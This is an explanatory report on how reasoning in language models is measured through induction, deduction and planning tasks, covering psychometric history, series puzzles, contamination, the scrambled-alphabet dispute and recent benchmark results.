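# Measuring Reasoning in Language Models with Inductive, Deductive and Planning Tasks

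## What reasoning means and how it was divided into tasks

Reasoning is drawing conclusions from information one already has. People reason when they predict the next term of a series, follow an argument or work out a route. Researchers now ask how well language models do the same. These models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a question or instruction.

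Nobody can observe reasoning directly, in a person or in a program. An evaluator sees the question, the answer and sometimes the working, and has to infer the rest. Psychologists have long had this problem with people, and they call a hidden attribute of this sort a construct. *Intelligence across humans and machines* (Da Silveira and Lopes, 2023) describes a construct as a concept devised to explain a latent trait from its outward signs in behaviour. To measure a construct, someone has to decide which tasks and scoring rules will count as measuring it, a decision called operationalisation. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring remarked that measurable intelligence is simply what intelligence tests test, and meant this as a complaint about the lack of a better definition. The complaint also applies to reasoning scores, because a score measures how a model did on certain tasks, and treating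 it as a measure of reasoning takes a further argument.

Evaluators of language models often split reasoning into three parts and give each part its own kind of task:

- Induction means inferring a general rule from particular cases. A typical item shows 3, 6, 12, 24 and asks for the next term. Most people answer 48, because each term doubles the one before. They could be wrong, since other rules also fit those four numbers.
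- Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. The usual item is a syllogism, an argument from two premises with words like "all", "some" or "no". From "all whales are mammals" and "no mammals are fish" it follows that no whales are fish.
- Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In a puzzle called the Tower of London, three coloured balls sit on three pegs of different heights, and the solver moves one ball at a time until the balls match a target arrangement. If the red ball has to move and the blue one lies on top of it, the blue one must go somewhere first, preferably somewhere it will not be in the way later.

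A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, so that different models can take the same test. For example, a benchmark might consist of five hundred syllogisms, scored by the share of correct answers. If the syllogisms and their answers are on a public website, a later model's training data may include them. This is called contamination, and it means the score partly measures memory. For this reason, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators keep their test items private. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the whole range of human mental abilities.) *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) recommends rephrasing the questions, or asking similar but distinct ones, to check whether the score drops.

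A benchmark can also become too easy. It is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for deduction in October 2025, so a stronger model could not score higher on that part of their assessment.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Given the sequence 3, 6, 12, 24, it might first list the differences between the numbers before answering that each number is double the one before.

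### From ability tests to fluid reasoning

Logicians distinguished induction from deduction long before anybody tested for them. The idea that they are separate abilities that people have in different amounts comes from a century of mental testing. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* traces it to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 compared scores on school-like tests and found that people who did well on one tended to do well on the others.

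Spearman's way of analysing such scores grew into factor analysis. This method uses the correlations between many tests taken by the same people to find a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would explain why scores on some tests rise and fall together.

Spearman explained test scores with a single general factor, plus a factor specific to each test. Louis Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to college students in the 1930s and found several narrower factors, including a single one for reasoning. In 1966 John Horn and Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use on new problems, from crystallised ability, which rests on what they have learned. The division of reasoning relevant to this report comes from John Carroll, who reanalysed 460 datasets in a 1993 book and arranged the results in three layers, with a general factor at the top, eight broad abilities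 below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. He placed induction, "general sequential reasoning" (roughly deduction), quantitative reasoning and speed of reasoning under fluid intelligence.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines this scheme with Horn and Cattell's, and most of the major individually administered intelligence tests are now based on it. Despite the shared name, Horn rejected the general factor and Carroll defended it. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that Richard Woodcock, a test author, brokered the label with Horn and Carroll in 1999 for practical reasons, and likens the result to an arranged marriage. McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

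Definitions of fluid reasoning are fairly stable, and *What is fluid intelligence (Gf)? (2006)* collects them, including Carroll's own wording. Fluid reasoning consists of deliberate, controlled mental operations on novel problems that a person cannot solve automatically. In an inductive task, people inspect some material and infer the concept, rule or trend that its items share. In a deductive task, they are given the rules and premises and work out what follows, often over two or more steps (hence the term "sequential" reasoning). Carroll wanted deductive tasks to carry "very little load of induction or rule-finding", and preferred them without a time limit so that the score would reflect mastery rather than speed. Quantitative reasoning can be inductive, deductive or both, and is distinguished by its mathematical material.

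Kyllonen lists number series, letter series and matrix puzzles as good measures of induction, and syllogisms as a good measure of deduction. Language model evaluations use similar tests, so two of the three kinds of task come directly from human testing.

Tasks correspond less closely to abilities than their labels suggest, though. McGrew began a factor analysis with Carroll in 2003 and finished it in 2022, using 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. A test's loading on a factor shows how closely the two are related. After the general factor was accounted for, a rule-finding test called Concept Formation loaded .54 on fluid reasoning. Analysis-Synthesis, a deductive test, loaded only .18 on fluid reasoning and .20 on quantitative knowledge. Number Series did not load on fluid reasoning at all in the final model, but loaded .39 on the quantitative factor. Continuing a number sequence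 is the standard example of an induction task, but among these teenagers it seems to have measured facility with numbers as well.

Carroll also warned against reading too much into a factor. Carroll thought that tests which fall on different factors probably involve different mental processes, but was much more careful about inferring a shared process from a shared factor.

### Where planning came from

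Carroll's synthesis lists induction and deduction among the narrow abilities under fluid reasoning, but not planning. According to Kyllonen, a US Army unit had already developed tests of foresight and planning during the Second World War, along with tests of nearly every other mental function it could think of. In the analysis of 46 tests, the one test named "Planning" loaded on visual processing (.29), as did tests about rotating blocks and fitting shapes together.

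This is weak evidence about planning in general because it concerns a single test, and the psychologists who did the analysis took that test to measure the visual scanning of a complicated field. Kyllonen quotes the psychologist Wendy Johnson's broader point that factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it". A battery with only one planning test was therefore unlikely to produce a planning factor.

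Neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage changes behaviour, made planning a measurable ability. *Assessment Tools for Executive Function and Adaptive Function Following Brain Pathology* credits Muriel Lezak with the field's umbrella term, executive functions. Lezak meant by it the capacities that let a person act independently and with a purpose. Tim Shallice designed the Tower of London test for patients with frontal lobe lesions. In Shallice's theory, such lesions damage a supervisory system that selects actions when routine ones are not enough. The original test had twelve problems of two to five moves, and Shallice expected these patients to have trouble from about four moves on, where the problems presumably require the supervisory system.

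Adele Diamond's later model of executive functions has three core functions: inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility. In this model, planning, problem solving and logical reasoning are higher functions that people build from these three. Neuropsychologists who follow Diamond therefore group reasoning and planning together as executive functions, a category that CHC theory does not use for either.

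Artificial intelligence contributed the other half of the planning tradition, the idea of search. Psychologists at first graded Tower of London problems by the number of moves, but problems with the same number of moves turned out to differ markedly in difficulty. The accepted explanation, according to *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test*, is the search space, a graph that represents the possible arrangements of the puzzle. The Tower of London has 36 arrangements, according to *Algorithms for the adaptive assessment of procedural knowledge and skills*, and legal moves connect them. A plan is a path through the graph from start to goal, and a problem is hard when the graph contains many wrong moves that look promising. One way to find a path is means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal and picks an action that reduces the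 difference.

Computer science has long treated reasoning and planning as related. A popular AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig groups "knowledge, reasoning and planning" under one heading, with separate headings for problem solving and learning. That may be why the people who built tests for language models found it natural to pair reasoning with planning.

Researchers still disagree about what the Tower of London measures. Some consider it a test of high-level control, while others consider it a test of lower-level procedural skill or working memory. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* adds that different ways of scoring it may not measure the same thing. According to some studies reviewed in *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*, which applies tests from the same family to language models, success also requires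 good visuospatial skills. These doubts about what the puzzle measures remain when evaluators use it to test language models.

So the three-part division combines two research traditions. Researchers came to treat induction and deduction as separate abilities by studying correlations between many people's test scores. Planning came to be seen as a separate ability through studies of patients with brain injuries and work on search programs. No single analysis produced all three, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be equally broad or equally distinct from one another.

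### Two current classifications

Two recent attempts to list the abilities that a generally intelligent AI would need still classify planning differently, though they draw on overlapping literature.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from CHC theory and name ten broad components, including "on-the-spot reasoning". Its definition closely follows that of fluid reasoning: the flexible control of attention to solve novel problems that learned habits alone cannot solve. It covers deduction, induction, theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), planning and adaptation. Unlike the CHC list, theirs leaves out quantitative reasoning, because mathematics has its own component, and adds planning. They test adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which people infer an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". According to *Assessment of executive functions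 in school-aged children*, neuropsychological batteries use the same test for cognitive flexibility, an executive function. McGrew co-wrote the paper with Hendrycks, so the departure from CHC is presumably deliberate.

Their planning item is a travel problem. Someone wants to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, all within 14 days, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Direct flights connect London with both other cities, but there are none between Bucharest and Reykjavik. London must therefore come in the middle, and Bucharest must come last because of the meeting. If a travel day counts for both cities, the answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The answer is a plan, but we found it through a short chain of deductions. The Tower of London task is different because each move changes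 which moves are possible next.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also name ten faculties, but they draw on cognitive science and neuroscience as well as psychometrics. Their "reasoning" faculty covers deduction, induction, abduction, analogy and mathematical reasoning. They put planning under executive functions, along with inhibitory control, working memory and cognitive flexibility, and describe it as a search that builds and prunes a kind of decision tree. Fluid reasoning, the broad heading in CHC, is one entry under "problem solving", a composite faculty that relies on both planning and reasoning.

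| Ability | CHC theory | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fluid reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning |
| Deduction | Fluid reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning |
| Planning | Not listed under fluid reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions |
| Mathematical reasoning | Fluid reasoning | Mathematical ability | Reasoning; also problem solving |
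| Fluid reasoning | A broad ability | Renamed on-the-spot reasoning | Problem solving |

The difference affects how the same answers are interpreted. A model that solves every syllogism but fails most Tower of London problems has a weakness in reasoning under the first classification, but intact reasoning and weak executive functions under the second. Number series could also fit two categories within the DeepMind scheme, because finding the rule is induction, while Burnell and colleagues define fluid reasoning as finding a pattern and applying it to a new problem.

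Powers and Dwyer (2003), in *Toward Specifying a Construct of Reasoning*, written for the testing organisation ETS, concluded that there is no single construct of reasoning and that several formulations can be equally useful, depending on the context and purpose. That seems true of these classifications too. Keeping planning separate, as the DeepMind group does, probably helps in diagnosing why a model fails at long jobs. A single heading may be enough for a quick measure of how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. Both approaches take their headings from research on people. Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition may not be relevant to AI systems, and that AI systems may have cognitive processes that people lack.

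### What the three parts leave out

A test battery made of sequences, syllogisms and planning puzzles leaves out much of what psychologists and computer scientists call reasoning. The clearest gap is abduction, the search for the best explanation of some facts. Kyllonen gives an example from a retired item of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Freezing food takes energy, so many people keep their freezers half empty and store only food that is already frozen. Yet half-empty freezers often use more energy than full ones, and the solver must explain why. No premise entails the answer, and there is no series of cases to generalise from, so the solver has to propose a hypothesis or at least recognise a good one.

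Analogy is harder to classify. Riverside Insights, which publishes the Woodcock-Johnson ability tests, classifies its verbal analogies test partly as induction and partly as word knowledge, whereas Burnell and colleagues treat analogy as a separate form of reasoning. They classify causal questions as commonsense problem solving rather than reasoning. Neither classification has a separate entry for probabilistic reasoning, although Russell and Norvig's textbook gives it a chapter. Hendrycks and colleagues treat probability as a topic in mathematics. Inductive conclusions are only ever probable, but an item that accepts only 48 as the answer doesn't measure how sure the solver is.

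Even on a standard task, some definitions count an answer as reasoning only if it was reached in a certain way. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind write that "Typically, automatic pattern matching would not be considered reasoning". The CHC definition of fluid reasoning has a similar exclusion, and Hendrycks and colleagues rule out problems that habit alone can solve. But the DeepMind group also states that its classification concerns what a system can accomplish and leaves open how the system does it. These two positions are hard to reconcile on a scored test, where a model that answers 48 because doubling series are common in its training text gets the same mark as a model that works out the rule.

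## Continuing a sequence as a test of induction

Most adults can continue 3, 6, 12, 24 in a second or two, but other series items can be a good deal harder. This one comes from a set of 4,500 that Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, used to test and train language models:

2, 5, 20, 23, 26, 104, 107, 110, 440, 443, ?

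The differences between neighbouring terms are 3, 15, 3, 3, 78, 3, 3, 330 and 3. Most steps add 3, and the three large jumps multiply by 4 (5 to 20, 26 to 104, 110 to 440). The operations are therefore +3, ×4, +3, +3, ×4, +3, +3, ×4, +3, which is the block "+3, ×4, +3" repeated three times. The next block starts with +3, so the answer is 446. Someone who spots both operations but misjudges the block might multiply by 4 instead and answer 1,772.

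### The steps of a solution

Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky gave the classic account of this process in 1963, with a computer simulation of people solving letter series. They published a later version in 1973, and Holzman, Glaser and Pellegrino (1976), in *Process training derived from a computer simulation theory*, describe its four steps. For the series a b m c d m e f m g h m, they work like this:

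1. Detect relations between letters. Thurstone's letter series need only three: the same letter, the next letter of the alphabet and the previous one. Here m keeps returning, and the other letters follow the alphabet.
2. Find the period, the regular interval at which a relation (or a break in one) recurs. The m comes every third letter, so the series splits into abm, cdm, efm, ghm.
3. State the rule, which has to give every position in the block a relation. The first letter follows the second letter of the previous block, the second letter follows the first, and the third is always m.
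4. Extrapolate. The solver keeps the rule in memory and produces i, j, m.

Continuing a sequence takes induction to find the rule, then something closer to deduction to apply it, because the rule and the terms so far leave only one possible continuation. A solver can find the right rule and still give a wrong answer by making an arithmetic mistake or miscounting letters.

Kotovsky and Simon wrote each rule in a compact notation and found that people had more trouble with series whose rules took more characters to write. Holzman and colleagues found the same in schoolchildren. The correlation between rule length and the number of errors was .79 in one group and .77 in another, close to the .80 that Kotovsky and Simon had found in high school students. The children got 72% of the blanks wrong when they needed the next letter of the alphabet, but 33% when a letter repeated.

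The researchers then trained some of the children to detect relations and find periods, without teaching them to state or apply a rule. Errors fell by 32% in this group and by 13% in the untrained group. This difference seems to support the simulation, but in a second experiment fifth-graders improved about as much from practice alone, though third-graders did not improve. The pattern of errors is probably better evidence that people go through something like these steps.

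### Many rules for one series

The answer 446 is right only if the series goes on as it began, and no finite series guarantees that. Take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Doubling gives 32. But suppose we mark points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line (a chord) and count the regions inside, placing the points so that no three chords cross at one spot. One point gives 1 region, two points give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. Six points give 31. The formula for n points is

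1 + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24,

which for n = 6 is 1 + 15 + 15.

Any number can come next. The doubling formula is 2^(n−1), and we can add c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) to it, where c is any constant. The added part is zero for the first five terms and 120c for the sixth. So the sixth term is 32 + 120c, and we can choose c to make that any number. Even a solver who has seen the 31 can't be sure of the rule, because c = −1/120 also gives 31 as the sixth term but gives 58 as the seventh, where the circle gives 57.

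The usual defence is that solvers should prefer the simplest rule that fits. The C-test, a set of computer-generated letter series from 1998, made this precise, as its co-inventor Hernández-Orallo (2026) explains in *Artificiality's First Exam*. A series qualifies only if it is "unquestionable", meaning that the shortest program that generates it and all others of about the same length continue it in the same way. The series a, b, b, c, c does not qualify because two programs of about equal length continue it differently: "the nth letter n times" gives c next, and "one a, then each letter twice" gives d.

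Bayes' rule gives the same preference a numerical form. Before seeing the series X, the solver assigns each rule h a prior probability P(h). Afterwards the probability of the rule is

P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the rules under consideration. Suppose doubling has a prior of 0.1 and the circle rule 0.001, and no other rule under consideration fits. Both rules predict 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with certainty, so P(X | h) is 1 for each. The probability of doubling is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001), or about 0.99. The five terms eliminated the rules that don't fit, but they did nothing to separate these two. The odds were 100 to 1 before the solver saw the series and they still are.

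So the choice between the rules depends on the prior. A common prior halves a rule's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down, which makes the result depend on the language the rules are written in. *Where Induction Runs Out* (Ganeshan, 2026) uses a code for rules that compute each term from the terms before it. In that code, doubling takes 16 bits and the circle series, as a rule about the five preceding terms, takes 74, so the odds in favour of doubling are 2^58 to 1. In English, "double the last number" and "count the regions of a circle cut by chords" differ in length by only a few words, so the odds would be much closer.

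A theorem limits this dependence by showing that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. But Hernández-Orallo points out that the constant can be as large as a translator between the two languages, and for a series of five or ten terms that may easily outweigh the difference between two rules. The new version of the C-test therefore uses a language model as its reference machine. A rule is an instruction in ordinary language, and it counts as simple if the model assigns its wording a high probability. "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" then has a simple rule, the Mediterranean countries in order from Italy. The series would have no short description for a minimal machine with no geographical information.

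An answer key thus reflects somebody's idea of simplicity. In an ordinary test, the item writers decide what is simple, and they expect arithmetic and the alphabet to come to mind first. That is reasonable for people who went to similar schools, but a solver who answers 31 and explains the circle gets no mark despite reasoning well.

### How test-builders make and grade series

The research organisation MITRE (2016) built a large suite of series tests with ETS, intended for research on highly educated adults. Each number item shows eight numbers and asks for the ninth. The items combine three basic rules:

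- Constant: add or subtract a fixed number. The series 51, 46, 41, 36, 31, 26, 21, 16 continues with 11.
- Checksum: add up the digits of a term. In 10, 11, 13, 17, 25, 32, 37, 47, each term is the previous one plus the sum of its digits, so the next is 47 + 4 + 7 = 58.
- Fibonacci: add the two previous terms. The series 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 continues with 89.

A hard item combines three or more rules, for example by applying one to the result of another. The test designers kept the arithmetic easy so that difficulty would come from the number of relations a solver has to keep in mind. For letter series, they counted this load as the number of times in each period that the solver has to update or hold a letter. Easy items have a load of one, medium items two and hard items three.

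Ganeshan gives a formula for how many terms an item should show when its rule computes each term from the r terms before it. The rule's coefficients may change with the position in the series, as polynomials of degree d. A program that looks for the shortest such rule typically finds it after (r+1)(d+1) + r + 2 terms, where the 2 is a safety margin. For the Fibonacci rule, r is 2 and d is 0, so the program needs seven terms. The size of the numbers makes no difference, as the program still needed seven terms when the starting value was multiplied by up to a trillion.

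The MITRE and ETS researchers tried out 120 number items on two samples of about 2,000 and 1,000 adults, each of whom took only some of them. They then fitted a standard statistical model in which the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b))).

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger solvers. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The final number test has 35 items and a limit of 30 minutes, and the number of correct answers converts to a scale on which zero is the expected performance of a first-year college student. The number test's reliability, the consistency of its scores on a scale from 0 to 1, is .87 to .88, while the letter test's reaches .96.

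Letter series correlated .77 with a test in which people continue a series of rotating arrows, but number series correlated only .61 with letter series and .57 with the arrows. This agrees with McGrew's finding that Number Series partly measures skill with numbers, and is a reason not to treat a number series score alone as a measure of induction.

The Letter and Number Series test described in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) is much shorter, with nine multiple-choice items. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Guessing is less likely to work on the number and letter tests from MITRE and ETS, where solvers must produce the answer themselves.

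The items in the MITRE suite are graded by memory load, which makes sense for people because they are not allowed to write anything down during the test. A reasoning model can look back at the steps it has written, so the items may not get harder for it in the same order. The suite's guide also contains the items and answer keys. Researchers are asked to keep this material secure, but the guide's cover says it is approved for public release with unlimited distribution, so some models may well have trained on it.

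### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

An argument about letter-string analogies, which are closely related to letter series, also centred on contamination. In these analogies, the solver has to infer a rule from one example and apply it to a new string. If a b c d changes to a b c e, for instance, most people say that i j k l changes to i j k m.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, problems like this and several other kinds of analogy. GPT-3 matched or surpassed people in most settings. They concluded that models like GPT-3 had acquired an emergent ability to solve a broad range of analogy problems without training on them.

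Letter-string problems appear on many web pages, though, and Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that GPT-3 might simply have seen similar ones. They included a randomly ordered alphabet in the question, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and changed the step from one letter to two. In this alphabet x y l k becomes x y l b, because b comes two places after k, so t n j r should become t n j a. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types of problem. It did well only on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which never require a letter that isn't already in the string. Accuracy among 121 students at the University of Washington stayed high throughout.

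Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, made seven alphabets of each sort, and added "alphabets" of non-letter symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger and did worst with symbols. When the problems had one added complication, such as a reversed or longer string, people got 36% right and GPT-4 27%, so the gap between them was mostly on the simplest problems.

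In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), the original researchers replied that the models failed at applying the rule. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to work out the position of each letter, and language models of the time were bad at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people. In 46% of GPT-4's errors, the answer followed a valid rule other than the intended one, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. A fair share of the answers marked wrong, for both GPT-4 and people, therefore reflected a different judgment about which rule was simplest.

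The reply is persuasive about the larger steps but less so about single steps. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet. In the code experiment, GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it worked without code, but with code it usually wrote out a long chain of reasoning first, so some of the improvement could have come from that reasoning. GPT-4 with code also answered only 60 problems at each step size, and when it declined to answer, the researchers asked again until it did.

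Recall of published letter strings can't explain all of GPT-3's original results either, because Webb and colleagues had invented some of the tasks themselves, including a grid puzzle with digits. Lewis and Mitchell also found that GPT-4's accuracy on this puzzle fell from 81% to 48% when the blank was no longer always in the bottom right corner. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 could often find the rule but failed to apply it in an unfamiliar alphabet. The evidence doesn't settle the question for GPT-3.

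### People and models in the number game

The number game shows more than a series item about which rules the solver considered, because a series item accepts only one answer. In the game, a player sees one or more numbers that belong to a hidden concept, such as 2 and 8, and judges whether each number from 1 to 100 also belongs. The concept may be a rule, such as "even numbers", or a neighbourhood, such as "numbers from 20 to 30".

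Here the examples can make one rule more likely than another even when both fit. If the examples are picked at random from the concept, they are more probable under a small concept than a large one. Psychologists call this the size principle. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the chance of picking 2 and then 8 is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, so the chance of the same picks is 1/2,500. A player who at first finds "even numbers" ten times as likely should still end up favouring powers of two by about 7 to 1.

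Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared existing data from people with the answers of o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on 255 sets of examples. They predicted the answers with a Bayesian model that weighs all the concepts by their probability. The mismatch between predictions and answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini. The difference was largest with only one example. Shown the number 10, people extended the concept to nearby numbers and to multiples, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 10.

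o1-mini was better described by a simpler strategy that ignores the priors and chooses the concept that makes the examples most probable. With this strategy, the mismatch fell to 0.42 for o1-mini and rose to 0.66 for people. The strategy also explains o1-mini's behaviour with one example. If that example is 10, the concept "just the number 10" makes it certain, and only a prior against such narrow concepts would stop a solver from choosing it. People and o1-mini both favoured rules over neighbourhoods, with fitted weights on rules of 0.9 for people and 1 for the model.

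Perhaps o1-mini was only being cautious. The researchers asked for a direct yes or no, and "no" is a defensible answer to whether 20 belongs with 10 when nobody has said what the concept is. They also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B, which generalised less well and less systematically. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the study is more useful as a guide to comparing the priors of people and models than as evidence of what current models do.

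### Series results from 2026

Cao and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 81% on number series like the one that ends in 446, while Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 55%. Neither was among the strongest models of 2026, and the team used them mainly to produce worked solutions for training smaller models.

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) returned to the scrambled alphabet in November and tested five newer models. Each model answered 600 problems with steps of one letter and 600 with steps of two.

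| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the study by Webb and colleagues scored 51.5% with steps of two, so four of the five models beat them. That group did far worse than the Washington students seem to have, so "human level" depends on which people are tested. GPT-5.4 has nearly saturated the test, scoring 89% on steps of one at its lowest reasoning effort and 99% at its highest. This fits the idea that much of the difficulty is careful bookkeeping.

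The averages include some unexpectedly low scores. With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the problems that involve fixing one wrong letter in a string, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 30% of the sorting problems. Long and colleagues also used a single scrambled alphabet from earlier work. Hodel and West had put their code and data online during the original dispute, so an alphabet that was unfamiliar to GPT-3 may be familiar to later models.

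For number series, Ganeshan tested the role of memory by asking models whether they recognised the series. The items came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue that many benchmarks draw on. Each model saw 20 terms and had to give the next three. On the series with a rule that Ganeshan's program could find, the results were:

| Model | Correct when it reported recognising the series | Correct when it did not |
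|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 |

Ganeshan concludes that benchmarks from this catalogue substantially measure memorisation. That looks right for Llama, but recognition made no real difference for GPT-4o, and with 17 series the gap for Claude could easily be chance. Ganeshan also found that all three models were more often confidently wrong on these series than on series for which the program found no lasting rule, where they mostly declined to give a formula. Ganeshan attributes this to recall as well. That explanation doesn't work for Llama, because at least 12 of the 13 series on which it was confidently wrong were ones it had not reported recognising. Misplaced confidence in a wrong rule seems just as likely.

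Asking a model whether it recognises an item is easy, but it relies on the model's own report. Generating new items avoids this problem, and Hernández-Orallo does this in the new C-test. A small language model estimates an item's difficulty in bits, from the fewest bits needed to encode an instruction that produces the continuation and the number of steps needed to carry out that instruction. The estimate doesn't require anyone to have solved the item, whereas designers of grid puzzles usually calibrate difficulty on people. Across twelve models, estimated difficulty had a correlation of −0.79 with success, so the items estimated to be harder mostly were. The test can also certify items well beyond what the strongest of the twelve could solve. Many of its series draw on general knowledge, like the one about Mediterranean countries, so a model that is good at finding rules may still fail an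 item because it doesn't know the facts.

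## Discovering a rule from grids and from one's own experiments

Someone who continues 3, 6, 12, 24 with 48 has shown only part of what it takes to discover a rule. The solver doesn't have to state the rule, and doesn't have to decide what evidence to collect because the four numbers are given. The item also ends with the answer, so it can't show whether the solver would give up a wrong idea after meeting a counterexample. People need all three skills when they work out what an unfamiliar machine does by pressing its buttons. Several newer tests are meant to measure these skills in language models.

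### Finding a rule and applying it

The dispute over scrambled alphabets was partly about whether GPT-4 failed to find the rule or failed to apply it. *Inductive or Deductive?* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues at UCLA and Amazon, 2024) separated the two steps with a method called SolverLearner. In one of its tasks, the model sees additions in an unknown number base, such as 76 + 76 = 174. Six plus six is twelve, but the sum ends in 4, so the carried 1 must stand for 8, which means the base is 8.

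The model sees eight example additions and writes a short Python program that does the same kind of addition. A Python interpreter then runs the program on new questions. The interpreter makes no arithmetic mistakes, so a wrong answer means the model found the wrong rule or coded it incorrectly.

The researchers compared this with two conditions in which GPT-4 did the additions itself. In one, they told it the base, and in the other they showed it only the eight examples, much as a sequence item does.

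| Base | Told the base, adds by itself | Sees examples, adds by itself | Sees examples, writes a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 26% | 100% |
| 9 | 70% | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 55% | 100% |
| 11 | 55% | 26% | 100% |
| 16 | 82% | 43% | 100% |

GPT-4 also scored 100% with SolverLearner on sentences with an altered word order, rooms with altered compass directions and three ciphers. Cheng and colleagues concluded that deduction, meaning the application of a given rule, was harder for these models than induction. In another experiment, they gave the older GPT-3.5 working code for the additions and asked it to execute the code without an interpreter. It got 40% right in base 8 and 15% in base 11.

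The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the question gave away most of the rule. The researchers told the model that the numbers were in an unknown base, so it only had to work out which one. They acknowledge that the task would become overwhelming without this restriction. The result also didn't carry over well to other models. Claude 3 Sonnet's programs got every addition wrong in bases 8 and 9, although the model got 71% right in base 8 when it was given the base and did the addition itself.

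Some of the evidence for weak deduction is doubtful too. With ordinary compass directions and no examples, GPT-4 placed the furniture correctly in only 12% of the rooms. With eight examples, it got all of them right. In the question without examples, a chair is described only as being to the east in a room 500 units wide, but the answer key puts it against the middle of the east wall. GPT-4 may have failed because it wasn't given this position.

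The researchers also left out prompts that ask for intermediate steps, so their results describe models from before reasoning models and shouldn't be read as current. The idea of having a model write its rule as a program is still relevant and reappears in work on the puzzles below.

### Grid puzzles

François Chollet published the best-known puzzles of this kind in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In a simple puzzle, the first grid might contain several blue shapes, and the second might be the same except that the largest shape is red. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid and produce the whole output, which can have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge,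 only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry.

A grid puzzle has a much larger space of possible rules than an addition problem in an unknown base, and nobody tells the solver what sort of rule to look for. But the solver still doesn't have to state the rule, and the puzzle designer chooses the examples. If the largest shape is also the leftmost one in every example, two different rules fit the examples, as can happen with number series.

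The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, now runs the tests and an annual contest. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) recounts the early results. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest entry scored 53.5% using test-time training, in which a model trains further during the test.

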